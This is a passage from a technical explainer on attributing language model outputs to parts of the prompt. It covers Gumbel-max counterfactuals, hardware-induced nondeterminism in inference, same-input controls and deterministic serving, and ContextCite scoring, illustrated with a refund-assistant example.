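Counterfactual stability rules this out. It allows an outcome to change from i to j only if the intervention has raised the probability of j relative to i, that is, if qⱼ/pⱼ is greater than qᵢ/pᵢ. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a sampler picks token A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a changed prompt moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, a stable sampler must still pick A.

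Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies the condition. For the refund, the ratios are 0.6 for "approve", 1 for "escalate" and 1.67 for "refuse". A recorded refusal therefore can't change, a recorded escalation can only become a refusal, and a recorded approval can become either of the other two. These limits explain the three zeros in the table of joint probabilities.

Stability is a plausible requirement, but mechanisms other than Gumbel noise also satisfy it, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. They also argue from a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, though they describe this step mainly as an appeal to precedent. In Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed score, independent noise of the same kind is added to every score, and the highest total wins. If there are more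 than two options and the choices follow the softmax function, the noise must be Gumbel. This result is sound for Thurstone's model, but it can't show that a particular company's server samples tokens that way.

Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, whose work Chatzi and colleagues cite, also question stability itself. They argue that its suitability depends on the application and that it sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Lorberbom and colleagues instead choose the mechanism by its performance on a stated task, such as estimating a treatment effect with little variance. By that standard, Gumbel noise isn't always best. In the refund example, it gives the same answer with and without S in 76.7 percent of runs, but the maximum possible is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 80 percent. Lorberbom and colleagues also prove that no single mechanism reaches the maximum for every pair of distributions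 over three outcomes.

### Recovering the noise

The investigator needs the noise for every token in the answer. The Gumbel-max method uses one random number per vocabulary entry at each step, so a 300-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 30 million numbers. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, which is 16 integers in the software they use, and recreate the noise from that state instead of storing it.

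Restarting the generator from the original seed can assign random numbers to the wrong tokens when the new input and the original contain different numbers of tokens. In one of Chatzi and colleagues' examples, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, and the investigator wants to know how the answer would have continued after "purple" instead. The investigator gives the model the question and the opening of the answer, up to and including "purple". The original run had already used several draws by that point, but the restarted generator gives its first draw to the token after "purple", which should have received a later one.

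When S is deleted from the prompt, the model still writes its answer from the beginning, so the draws line up if the software counts them from the first output token. If it counts from the start of the prompt, the first output token might be number 401 with the full document and number 380 with the shortened one, and the two runs would use different noise throughout. Matching the saved states by position in the output avoids this.

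Even correctly matched noise becomes less meaningful once the texts diverge. If the counterfactual answer contains one extra word near the beginning, every later draw applies to a different part of the sentence. Noise that favoured "damaged" as the twelfth token may now be used where a verb should go.

Often nobody saved the random noise used to generate the output. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to reconstruct plausible noise from the recorded text, as long as the investigator can compute the model's logits. At each position, the method draws the winning total (the recorded token's logit plus its noise) from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of Σ exp(logit). It then draws totals for the other tokens, none of which may exceed the winning total. Subtracting each token's logit from its total leaves the noise. If the counterfactual text runs longer than the original, the extra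 positions get fresh noise.

Suppose this procedure gives totals of 0.9 for "approve", −0.4 for "refuse" and −1.0 for "escalate". Without S, the first two become 0.39 and 0.11, so this reconstruction ends in approval, though another may end in refusal. Over many reconstructions, the proportions of "approve", "refuse" and "escalate" approach 0.6, 0.33 and 0.07. Reconstructed noise therefore gives a distribution over the answers consistent with the record, rather than the single answer that saved noise would give for the run.

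### What shared noise does to real texts

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story diverged from the original within a few words. With the original noise, it followed the original through the voyage and the sighting of the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Changing the name, which seems irrelevant to the plot, shifted the probabilities enough to replace a sad ending with a happy one.

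For a larger test, they took 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. They replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered texts for the models to continue. For both models, the continuations were closer to the originals with shared noise than with fresh noise. Inverse-transform sampling, tested on Llama, fell between the two. The test confirms that sharing noise keeps texts similar, as intended, but not that the resulting texts are what the model "would have written", because there is no independent record to compare them with.

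The same researchers also looked for bias by having the models invent census records and then changing a person's sex. When the men Llama invented were changed to women, most of their incomes stayed the same or fell. When the women were changed to men, most of their incomes stayed the same or rose. The invented men and women originally had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have missed this. The sample had only 114 people. How the runs share noise doesn't affect the average change in income, but it can affect how many people's incomes rise, fall or stay the same.

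Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They used MEMIT, a technique that rewrites a fact by adjusting a small part of a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, most of which had nothing to do with the Louvre, and generated counterfactual versions of these continuations from the edited model. The original and counterfactual continuations differed by 10 to 15 percent in normalised edit distance, both for this change and for a similar one that moved koalas to New Zealand.

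With shared noise, an unedited model would reproduce its own sentence exactly, apart from numerical error, so a difference suggests that the edit changed the output. Fresh noise would make two continuations differ even if the edit had no side effects. The exact percentage still depends on the choice of Gumbel noise, so it works better for comparing editing techniques than for measuring damage in absolute terms.

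In a further test on 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent of the counterfactual versions mentioned Rome and 45.4 percent still mentioned Paris. The versions that mentioned Rome often changed in other ways. For example, one sentence about admiring the museum's artwork turned into one about exploring the city's attractions.

### Beckers's objection

Beckers thinks this method answers a more specific question than the one people usually ask. An ideal sampler is truly random, so there is no hidden number to infer. To find out what the assistant might have said without S, we should run it without S. This gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, whatever the recorded output was.

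He supports this with a nondeterministic causal model, in which each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes and no separate noise term. Observing an event shows what those causes produced on that occasion, but not what different causes would have produced. A language model's prompt is a direct cause of every output token, so changing it changes the causes of every token, and the recorded run doesn't show what the new output would have been. On this view, Gumbel noise adds a bias towards outputs that resemble the original, which may be useful but isn't part of what the counterfactual means.

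The proposal is very practical because it works with any model that accepts a prompt. But any change to the prompt means a fresh draw, so the probability of necessity equals the one-draw test's chance of a changed answer, which is 0.7 for S and 0.5 for the irrelevant opening hours. Reporting the 0.7 without the 0.5 would greatly overstate what S did.

A small change to Beckers's model would avoid this result. If the direct cause of a token is the distribution that reaches the sampler rather than the text, then removing the opening hours leaves the causes unchanged and the recorded approval stands. But this works only if the distribution doesn't change at all. Almost any deletion shifts it slightly, and even a tiny shift would bring back the full redraw.

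Beckers also gives a formula meant to express the stable counterfactuals in his own framework. It starts from the new distribution, removes the outcomes that stability rules out and rescales the rest. This isn't equivalent to sharing Gumbel noise. After a recorded approval, stability rules out nothing, so the formula returns the new distribution unchanged, with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. After a refusal or an escalation, stability rules out approval. Averaged over all recorded answers, the formula therefore implies that the assistant would approve only 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 percent of refunds without S, while shared Gumbel noise gives the correct rate of 30 percent.

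### If someone logged the seed

The obvious reply to Beckers is that real samplers aren't ideal, because they use pseudo-random numbers. Given the recorded seed and code, the process is deterministic, so there is a definite answer to what the same program would have produced from the shortened document.

Beckers anticipates this and gives two reasons for resisting it. The practical one is that language models normally keep no record of their random states. That is true of most deployments, but logging them is a choice, and Chatzi and colleagues show that the record can be small. His other reason is that a literal reading makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. If a program takes its seed from the clock, what it would have said to a different prompt depends on whether the question is about Tuesday or Wednesday. This is why programmers usually describe a random program by its distribution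 of outputs.

The point about Tuesday and Wednesday is strong for questions about the model in general, but weaker for a question about one run on a Tuesday, because the particular program that ran then paid the refund. Still, a definite answer about that run may not be satisfying. In the inverse-transform example, the order of two entries in a vocabulary list determined whether the customer would have received a refusal or reached a human. The answer is correct for that program, but it is a poor guide to how S affected the decision.

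The reply also requires knowing the real sampler, since a seed determines an output only together with the code that uses it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max as its default sampler for choosing tokens. For a system that uses this sampler, Gumbel counterfactuals describe the existing program, so Beckers's complaint that the method replaces the sampler doesn't apply. For a commercial service with unpublished code, Gumbel noise remains an assumption.

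A saved random state and the original code are therefore enough to determine what this run would have produced, if the hardware can reproduce the model's probabilities. Without them, we can tell the customer only that S raised the chance of approval from 0.3 to 0.5, and that the probability that S was necessary for the approval is between 0.4 and 1.

### Choosing between fresh and shared draws

Fresh draws are the right choice for checking a model's predictions about itself. If the assistant claims that it would probably have refused without S, it is fair to compare that claim with its actual behaviour on the shortened document, as Beckers suggests, because the model has no access to the random noise behind its earlier output.

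Beckers also recommends fresh draws for counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change in the prompt that leads to a very different output. Shared noise keeps the output close to the original, which makes such changes harder to find. This is a fair objection to stable noise, but fresh draws can change the output by chance alone, so the search should compare each deletion with repeated runs on the unchanged document.

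Chatzi and colleagues propose shared draws for someone who likes most of a text and wants to change a few words without losing the rest. Shared draws also help with comparing models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe an evaluator who receives two copies of one model without knowing that they are identical. The copies agree every time if they share draws, but with independent draws they will disagree on some questions by chance, and the evaluator will need many answers to establish that neither is better.

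The gain comes from an identity about variances. For scores X and Y,

variance of X − Y with independent draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of X and Y with shared draws.

The same identity applies to two versions of a prompt. If an approval scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the variance of the difference between the full and the shortened document is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.46 with independent draws. With shared Gumbel noise, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the variance falls to 0.16. Measuring the effect of S with a standard error of 5 percentage points then takes 64 pairs of runs instead of 184. A badly chosen sampler can increase the variance instead. The one that sorts tokens by probability has a covariance of −0.15, which raises the variance to 0.76.

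Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on multiple-choice computer science questions. Using the same noise for both models reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same accuracy by 40 percent, and by 75 percent for models that were more alike. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing the noise made practically no difference. A prompt and a version of it with one sentence removed will often behave like two similar models, at least until their answers diverge.

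Sharing draws doesn't change the average difference between two models, but it can change how often one beats the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 questions from six models. With independent draws, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first. With shared draws, the uncompressed model ranked first alone. They suggest that an apparent advantage with independent draws may be due to randomness. But people who use two chatbots get independent draws, so the win rate from independent draws correctly describes how often they will prefer one answer to the other.

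In the refund example, too, the 20-point effect of S is a difference between averages, so it doesn't depend on how the runs share their noise. A claim that S was necessary for 40 percent of approvals is about pairs of answers, so anyone making it has to specify the sampler.

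## Measuring hardware noise before the test

Replaying a run from its saved seed works only if the hardware produces the same probabilities the second time, and on a shared server it often doesn't. Greedy decoding has the same weakness, although many people choose it to get one fixed answer per prompt. An investigator who deletes a sentence and gets a different output therefore needs to know how often the output changes when nothing is deleted.

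### Why the same prompt gives different numbers

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004 and rounds this to 1000, and the same thing happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8 and then 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

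Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that language models commonly use. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016, 1 and 0.0027 gives exactly 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result, though the order can still change the last digit of other sums.

A language model computes many long sums for every token, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits them among its processors. A kernel is the small program that carries out one such operation. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. When the request is alone, two processors share the work and the kernel computes (a + b) + (c + d). When three other requests arrive, there is enough work for each processor to take whole requests, so the kernel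 computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The second order is faster for the larger batch, but rounding can make the result different.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes hardware noise in language model outputs to changes in batch size. A server groups requests that arrive together, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though no information passes between their requests. The common explanation, that GPU processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time, and the kernels that a language model normally uses to generate text are repeatable as long as the batch size stays the same.

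These differences rarely change a token unless the top candidates are nearly tied, as "eggs" and "butter" are in the recipe. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding chose a different word each time, and the two answers diverged from there.

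Fixing the seed doesn't remove the effect of hardware noise on sampled text. Suppose random draws below 0.5 produce approval and higher draws produce refusal. A draw of 0.499 then produces approval, but if rounding lowers the cutoff to 0.498, the same draw produces refusal. Even if such a change has only a 0.1 percent chance of occurring at each token, about a quarter of 300-token answers would contain at least one. Some servers also tie their random numbers to a request's place in the batch, and Zhao and colleagues had to tie them to the request itself so that it would receive the same draws wherever it was processed.

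### How much repeated runs differ

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random will differ at least 92 percent of the time, because no text accounts for more than 7.8 percent of the total.

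All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have split off later. Queens is part of New York City, so an investigator who sorted the answers by birthplace could put both groups in one category.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran them again on a server handling six new requests per second. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, however, the next one usually followed almost immediately.

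Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, testing four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model running in BF16, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, or fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 maths problems, it was about 1 point. The texts varied much more than the scores. On the larger set, over 90 percent of the model's answers diverged at some point between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

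For attribution, changes in the probabilities are more informative than changes in the text. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these probability changes by running exam questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, on four models and four types of chip. They tracked the ten most likely tokens at each step. For about 90 percent of these candidates, the highest and lowest probabilities in the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For roughly 1 percent, the gap reached 5 percentage points. Most of the candidates had almost no probability to begin with, however, and the noise was much larger for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

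The softmax function explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change in logits has different effects on the probabilities. With two candidate tokens,

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in the gap between the logits.

If rounding changes the gap by 0.04, a probability of 0.5 moves by 1 percentage point, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.04 percentage points. The refund assistant's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are all in the range that is sensitive to rounding.

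The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues used one GPU and batches of 2 to 16, and found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues used at least two GPUs and batches of 8 to 32, and found more variation with smaller ones. An investigator can't rely on either result as a general rule and should measure the noise on the system that will run the test.

### What the noise does to each test

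Greedy ablation is the most vulnerable to hardware noise. Suppose for another customer "approve" has a probability of 0.410 and "refuse" 0.409. The investigator deletes the shop's opening hours, the new request lands in a different batch, and the answer changes to "refuse". The opening hours then appear to be a cause, although only the batch made the difference. If the test compares exact text and the answers vary as much as those about Feynman, it will flag nearly every sentence in the document as a cause.

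Perfectly repeatable hardware would only partly fix this. Deleting the opening hours also changes the probabilities slightly, which can be enough to reverse such a near-tie. The same change would then appear on every run, but it would still be almost no evidence of how much the sentence matters. An investigator who can see the probabilities should check whether a changed answer came from a near-tie.

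Scoring is more robust because the recorded text is fixed, so a flipped token can't change the tokens that follow. Only the small errors in each token's log probability remain. If these are about 0.005 per token and unrelated to one another, the total for a 300-token text will vary by about 0.005 × √300 = 0.09. Deleting S changed the log probability of the recorded letter by 0.51, which is much larger than this variation, but an effect of 0.05 would be too small to distinguish from it.

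Fu and colleagues' finding that noise is small for probabilities near zero doesn't carry over to log probabilities. If a token is very unlikely, a small change in its logit hardly affects its probability but changes its log probability by nearly the same amount. A recorded text with several surprising words can therefore have a noisier score than a predictable text of the same length.

Resampling mixes the numerical noise with the much larger sampling noise. If the investigator alternates between the full and shortened documents, both are run with the same mixture of batch sizes, and the numerical noise has little effect on the difference between their results. If the investigator instead runs the full document only on a quiet evening and the shortened one only on a busy morning, the server load also differs between the two conditions.

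Suppose the busy server lowers the probability of approval by 1 percentage point. With 200 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, which is large enough to hide the bias. With 40,000 runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 0.35 points, and the server's bias will look like a small but convincing effect of the deleted sentence. The bias may be larger if one condition runs on a different type of GPU or in a different number format.

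Yuan and colleagues argue that people who sample in BF16 may need substantially more runs to reach the same statistical confidence. Their evidence is the spread in average accuracy across six setups, which was usually smaller in FP32. But one model had no spread in FP32 on the 30 competition problems. Fresh random draws would almost never produce that, so the setups probably shared seeds and generated the same texts in FP32. Repeating a sample makes a result easier to reproduce, but it doesn't bring the average closer to the model's true accuracy. An investigator who uses fresh seeds and alternates conditions should need few extra runs to compensate for rounding.

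### Running a same-input control

A same-input control repeats the unchanged prompt under the conditions of the real test to show how much the result varies. It should measure the same outcome as the test. If the test compares answer categories, the control counts how often the category changes. If the test compares log probabilities, the control measures their spread.

Before starting, the investigator should record the model version, number format, GPU type and count, batch size or server load, decoding settings, and the version of the serving software (the program that receives requests and runs the model). The investigator should also record whether the server caches its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. Deleting sentence 15 leaves the first 14 sentences unchanged, so the server may use cached results for the shortened document that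 it had to compute from scratch for the full one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists this kind of cache, along with batching, as a reason temperature zero doesn't give repeatable text. The simplest precaution is to turn the cache off for every run.

The control runs should be mixed in with the ablation runs in random order. If they were done first, one after another on an idle machine, the batch size would be the same every time and the control might show no noise at all. But the real test might run 20 versions of the document at once, alongside other people's requests.

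Suppose the investigator scores the recorded letter on the unchanged document 20 times, and the largest difference from a reference score is 0.09. Deleting S changes the score by 0.51, deleting the opening hours changes it by 0.04, and deleting a sentence about packaging changes it by 0.11. S clearly has an effect. The effect of the opening hours is unresolved because the test can't distinguish it from rounding, but it may not be zero.

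The sentence about packaging is harder to judge. Its difference is larger than any in the control runs, but the investigator has tested 20 sentences, and one of them was bound to have the largest difference. If all 20 were irrelevant, the largest of the 40 differences would be equally likely to come from a deletion or from the control. With 380 control runs, the chance that it came from a deletion would fall to 20/400, or 5 percent. It usually takes less compute to rerun the sentences that come out just above the control and see whether their effects persist.

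For greedy ablation, the control gives a false alarm rate. If the answer category changes in 3 of 20 control runs, about 3 of 20 irrelevant deletions should change it as well, so finding four deletions that change it is no evidence that any of them removed a real cause. A control with no changes suggests that the output is stable but doesn't prove it. If the true rate were 14 percent, a set of 20 runs would still show no changes about 5 percent of the time.

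For resampling, comparing output frequencies between two sets of runs on the unchanged document measures sampling and numerical noise together. Smaller effects require more runs to detect. If the investigator can see the model's probabilities, comparing them across repeated runs measures the numerical noise alone, with far fewer runs.

### Making the hardware repeatable

For a small test on one's own hardware, the easiest remedy is to send one request at a time. Gond and colleagues point out that turning off batching makes generation repeatable but severely reduces a server's capacity. The lost capacity is a serious problem for a company with thousands of customers, but usually not for an investigator who only needs to test the deletion of 20 sentences.

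Larger tests can use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published a set of these kernels, and with them all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

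Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this as an option. LMSYS tested SGLang's version, called deterministic mode, on prompts of different lengths cut from the same long text, similar to the prompts in an ablation. In 50 trials, one of these prompts produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode took 34 percent longer on average with the two faster of three attention kernels. At its release it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

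More recent measurements suggest that the slowdown can be larger. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found reductions of up to 74 percent for vLLM 0.25.0 with much larger models. Both groups were proposing alternatives, so they had an interest in showing that the existing option is slow, but Thinking Machines Lab's own timings also show that it is considerably slower.

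Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, instead generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them by recomputing them in blocks of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. Suppose it has generated three tokens and only the first matches the check. It keeps that token, replaces the second with the one from the check, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the stored calculations behind the accepted tokens, since small differences there could affect later tokens. In the worst of eight workloads, with every request checked, it had to regenerate about 11 percent of the tokens.

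LLM-42 has the advantage of checking only the requests that need repeatable output. With 11 requests running at once, one of which needed such output, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced the whole server's throughput from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while throughput with LLM-42 was 911. A company could therefore run an attribution on its live system without slowing its customers' requests very much.

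Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the size of the batch instead. Their system, CoRun, reads each prompt on its own. When generating answers, it fills the batch with dummy entries until it reaches a fixed size, such as 256. This works well on a busy server, but when only one request is active, nearly all the computation goes to dummy entries. To check CoRun, they ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Every token and log probability matched exactly. The answers were at most eight tokens long, so the test is less direct evidence about long texts.

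Higher precision makes the order of addition matter less, although the order can still vary. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged.

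The table gives each reported slowdown as the time taken relative to ordinary serving. The slowdowns come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Remedy | Time relative to ordinary serving | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang | 1.3 to 1.6 (Gond and colleagues) | Different hardware, GPU count or software |
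| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Up to 3.8 (Zhao and colleagues) | Different hardware, GPU count or software |
| LLM-42, one request in 11 checked | 1.02 (Gond and colleagues) | Different hardware, GPU count or software |
| CoRun, one generation step | 1.7 (Zhao and colleagues) | Different hardware, GPU count or software |
| FP32 | About 2 (Yuan and colleagues) | Very close ties |

The number of GPUs is easy to overlook. Large models are often split across several GPUs, and their partial results then have to be added together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that batch-invariant kernels don't help if the number of GPUs changes, and operators routinely change it to improve performance. An investigator who runs the full document on two GPUs and the shortened one on four can therefore get a spurious difference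 even in deterministic mode.

These remedies also have a drawback specific to attribution. If the recorded answer came from ordinary kernels in BF16, rerunning the prompt in FP32 or with other kernels tests a slightly different system. The difference is unlikely to matter for a 20-point effect, but it could decide a near-tie. LLM-42's check is less affected, though it may replace a token that the ordinary kernels would have chosen.

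Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, where every run gives exactly the same output, from distributional reproducibility, where the outputs vary but their frequencies stay the same. Resampling needs only distributional reproducibility, so random ordering and a control will normally be enough. Greedy ablation and counterfactuals that reuse a saved seed depend on single runs, so they benefit most from deterministic hardware.

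### Regenerating a text from its seed

With a saved seed, the natural control is to try to regenerate the recorded answer from the original prompt. If the new answer matches exactly, the investigator can delete S and run the same seed again. If it doesn't, any difference after the deletion may come from the hardware.

With deterministic serving, SGLang accepts a seed for each request and uses it to generate Gumbel noise, so the same input and seed give the same output even above temperature zero. Gumbel-max counterfactuals require the same kind of noise, so SGLang is convenient for comparing factual and counterfactual runs.

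An inexact match can still be useful. *DiFR* (2025) introduces a test for whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. A verifier with the same model and seed computes which token the sampler should have picked at each position and measures how far the provider's token deviates from it. In the earlier table of Gumbel draws, "approve" had a total of 0.11 and "refuse" had −0.70. If the provider had recorded "refuse", its total would be 0.81 below the winner's, which is far too much for ordinary rounding, though rounding could plausibly explain a gap of 0.001. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a few thousand tokens were enough for the method to reliably detect all the major misconfigurations tested.

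An investigator could use the same approach to find out why a recorded answer can't be reproduced. Numerical noise is the likely cause if only a few recorded tokens miss being selected, each by a small margin, while frequent large misses suggest the wrong seed, settings or model. In that case, the investigator should find the mistake before doing the counterfactual run.

### Testing through a closed API

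People who use a model only through a company's interface can't choose the kernels, GPUs, number format or batch size. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove the variation these cause in a managed service. The company may also update the model without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI offers a seed and a "system_fingerprint", a code that helps users notice changes in its system, but promises only "mostly consistent" output.

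The prompt may change between runs. An assistant that searches a database or remembers earlier conversations can add different material each time, and this material doesn't appear in the customer's message. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the complete input the model received and replaying it. For the refund assistant, this means storing the retrieved policies and account history with the customer's request, then deleting S from the stored copy.

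A user of a closed service can still randomise the order of the runs, keep them close together in time and include unchanged prompts throughout. If the fingerprint changes halfway through, the user should analyse the runs before and after the change separately, each with its own controls. The controls are necessary even if the fingerprint stays the same, because the load may still differ between runs. Resampling is usually better than greedy ablation here, because the user can't prevent a near-tie from flipping but can count how often each answer appears.

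## Scoring the recorded output with parts of the prompt removed

An investigator who can see a model's probabilities can test a deletion without generating any new text. Scoring keeps the recorded output fixed and compares its probability under two prompts. If y is the recorded output, x the full prompt and x′ the prompt with one part removed, then

score of the removed part = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′).

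In teacher forcing, the software feeds the recorded tokens to the model, regardless of which tokens the model rates most likely, and saves the probability the model assigns to each. Because the whole text is already known, the model can process it in one pass, which is much faster than generating it. Nothing is sampled, so there is no sampling noise and one pass per prompt is enough. Only numerical noise remains, which a same-input control can measure.

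The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Suppose S says that the item arrived broken, and the recorded answer is "Approved because it arrived broken".

| Token | Probability with S | Probability without S | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| because | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
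| arrived | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| broken | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.79 |
| Whole answer | 0.048 | 0.0042 | 2.44 |

A score of 2.44 nats (a nat is the unit for differences in natural logarithms) means the answer is e^2.44, or about 11, times more likely with S than without it. Only 0.51 nats come from the decision. Most of the rest comes from the word "broken", which the model would rarely have written without S. An investigator interested only in the decision can score the first token alone, and one interested in the stated reason can score the other four tokens with "Approved" held fixed, which gives 1.93 nats.

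### ContextCite

Deleting the 20 sentences of the refund document one at a time takes 21 passes, including one for the full document. This leave-one-out test is slow for long documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used one set of Wikipedia articles that averaged 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872. Its method deletes many sentences at once and estimates the effect of each from a few dozen passes. The method is meant to find the sentences that caused a statement, which are not always the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the document supports it.

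ContextCite first makes random versions of the document, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. We can write a version as a list v, where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is kept and 0 if it is removed. For each version, the method computes f(v), the model's probability of producing the recorded response given that version.

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so a sum of separate effects doesn't describe them well. ContextCite therefore converts each probability to its log-odds,

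g(v) = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ),

which can take any value. For a long response f(v) is tiny, and g(v) is practically equal to log f(v).

The last step is to fit a simple formula that predicts g(v) from the list of surviving sentences. For the refund document it would be

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₂₀v₂₀.

The fit uses LASSO regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |w₂₀|). The penalty keeps a weight at exactly zero unless changing it would reduce the error by more than it increases the penalty. The weights are the attribution scores, and the fitted formula is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the language model.

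Ordinary regression needs at least as many versions as there are weights. LASSO can work with fewer if most weights are really zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. With d sentences, of which k matter, the number of versions needed grows in proportion to k log d. Going from 100 sentences to 200 therefore requires only about 15 percent more versions for the same k. In one example, 32 versions of a 98-sentence document were enough to explain a statement about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences seemed to be mainly responsible, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

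### Checking the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues check attribution scores in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log probability after deleting the k sentences with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without the k highest-scoring sentences).

A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests the whole set of scores instead of only the highest. The investigator makes new versions of the document with random sentences removed and predicts the effect of each version by adding up the scores of its remaining sentences. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so it equals 1 if the predictions put the versions in the same order as the actual probabilities.

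Suppose ContextCite gives S a weight of 0.8, gives a sentence about the returns deadline a weight of 0.5, and gives every other sentence zero. Four new versions might turn out like this:

| Sentences kept | Predicted effect | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| S and the deadline | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| S only | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The deadline only | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

The predictions rank the first two versions correctly and swap the last two, so the LDS is 0.8. A real check needs many more versions. LDS depends only on the order, so a method that doubled every effect would get the same score.

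The ContextCite experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions about documents and one of news articles to summarise. On two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, 32 random versions were enough for ContextCite to match or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out scores and the model's attention weights, which set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi, so it isn't a reliable substitute.

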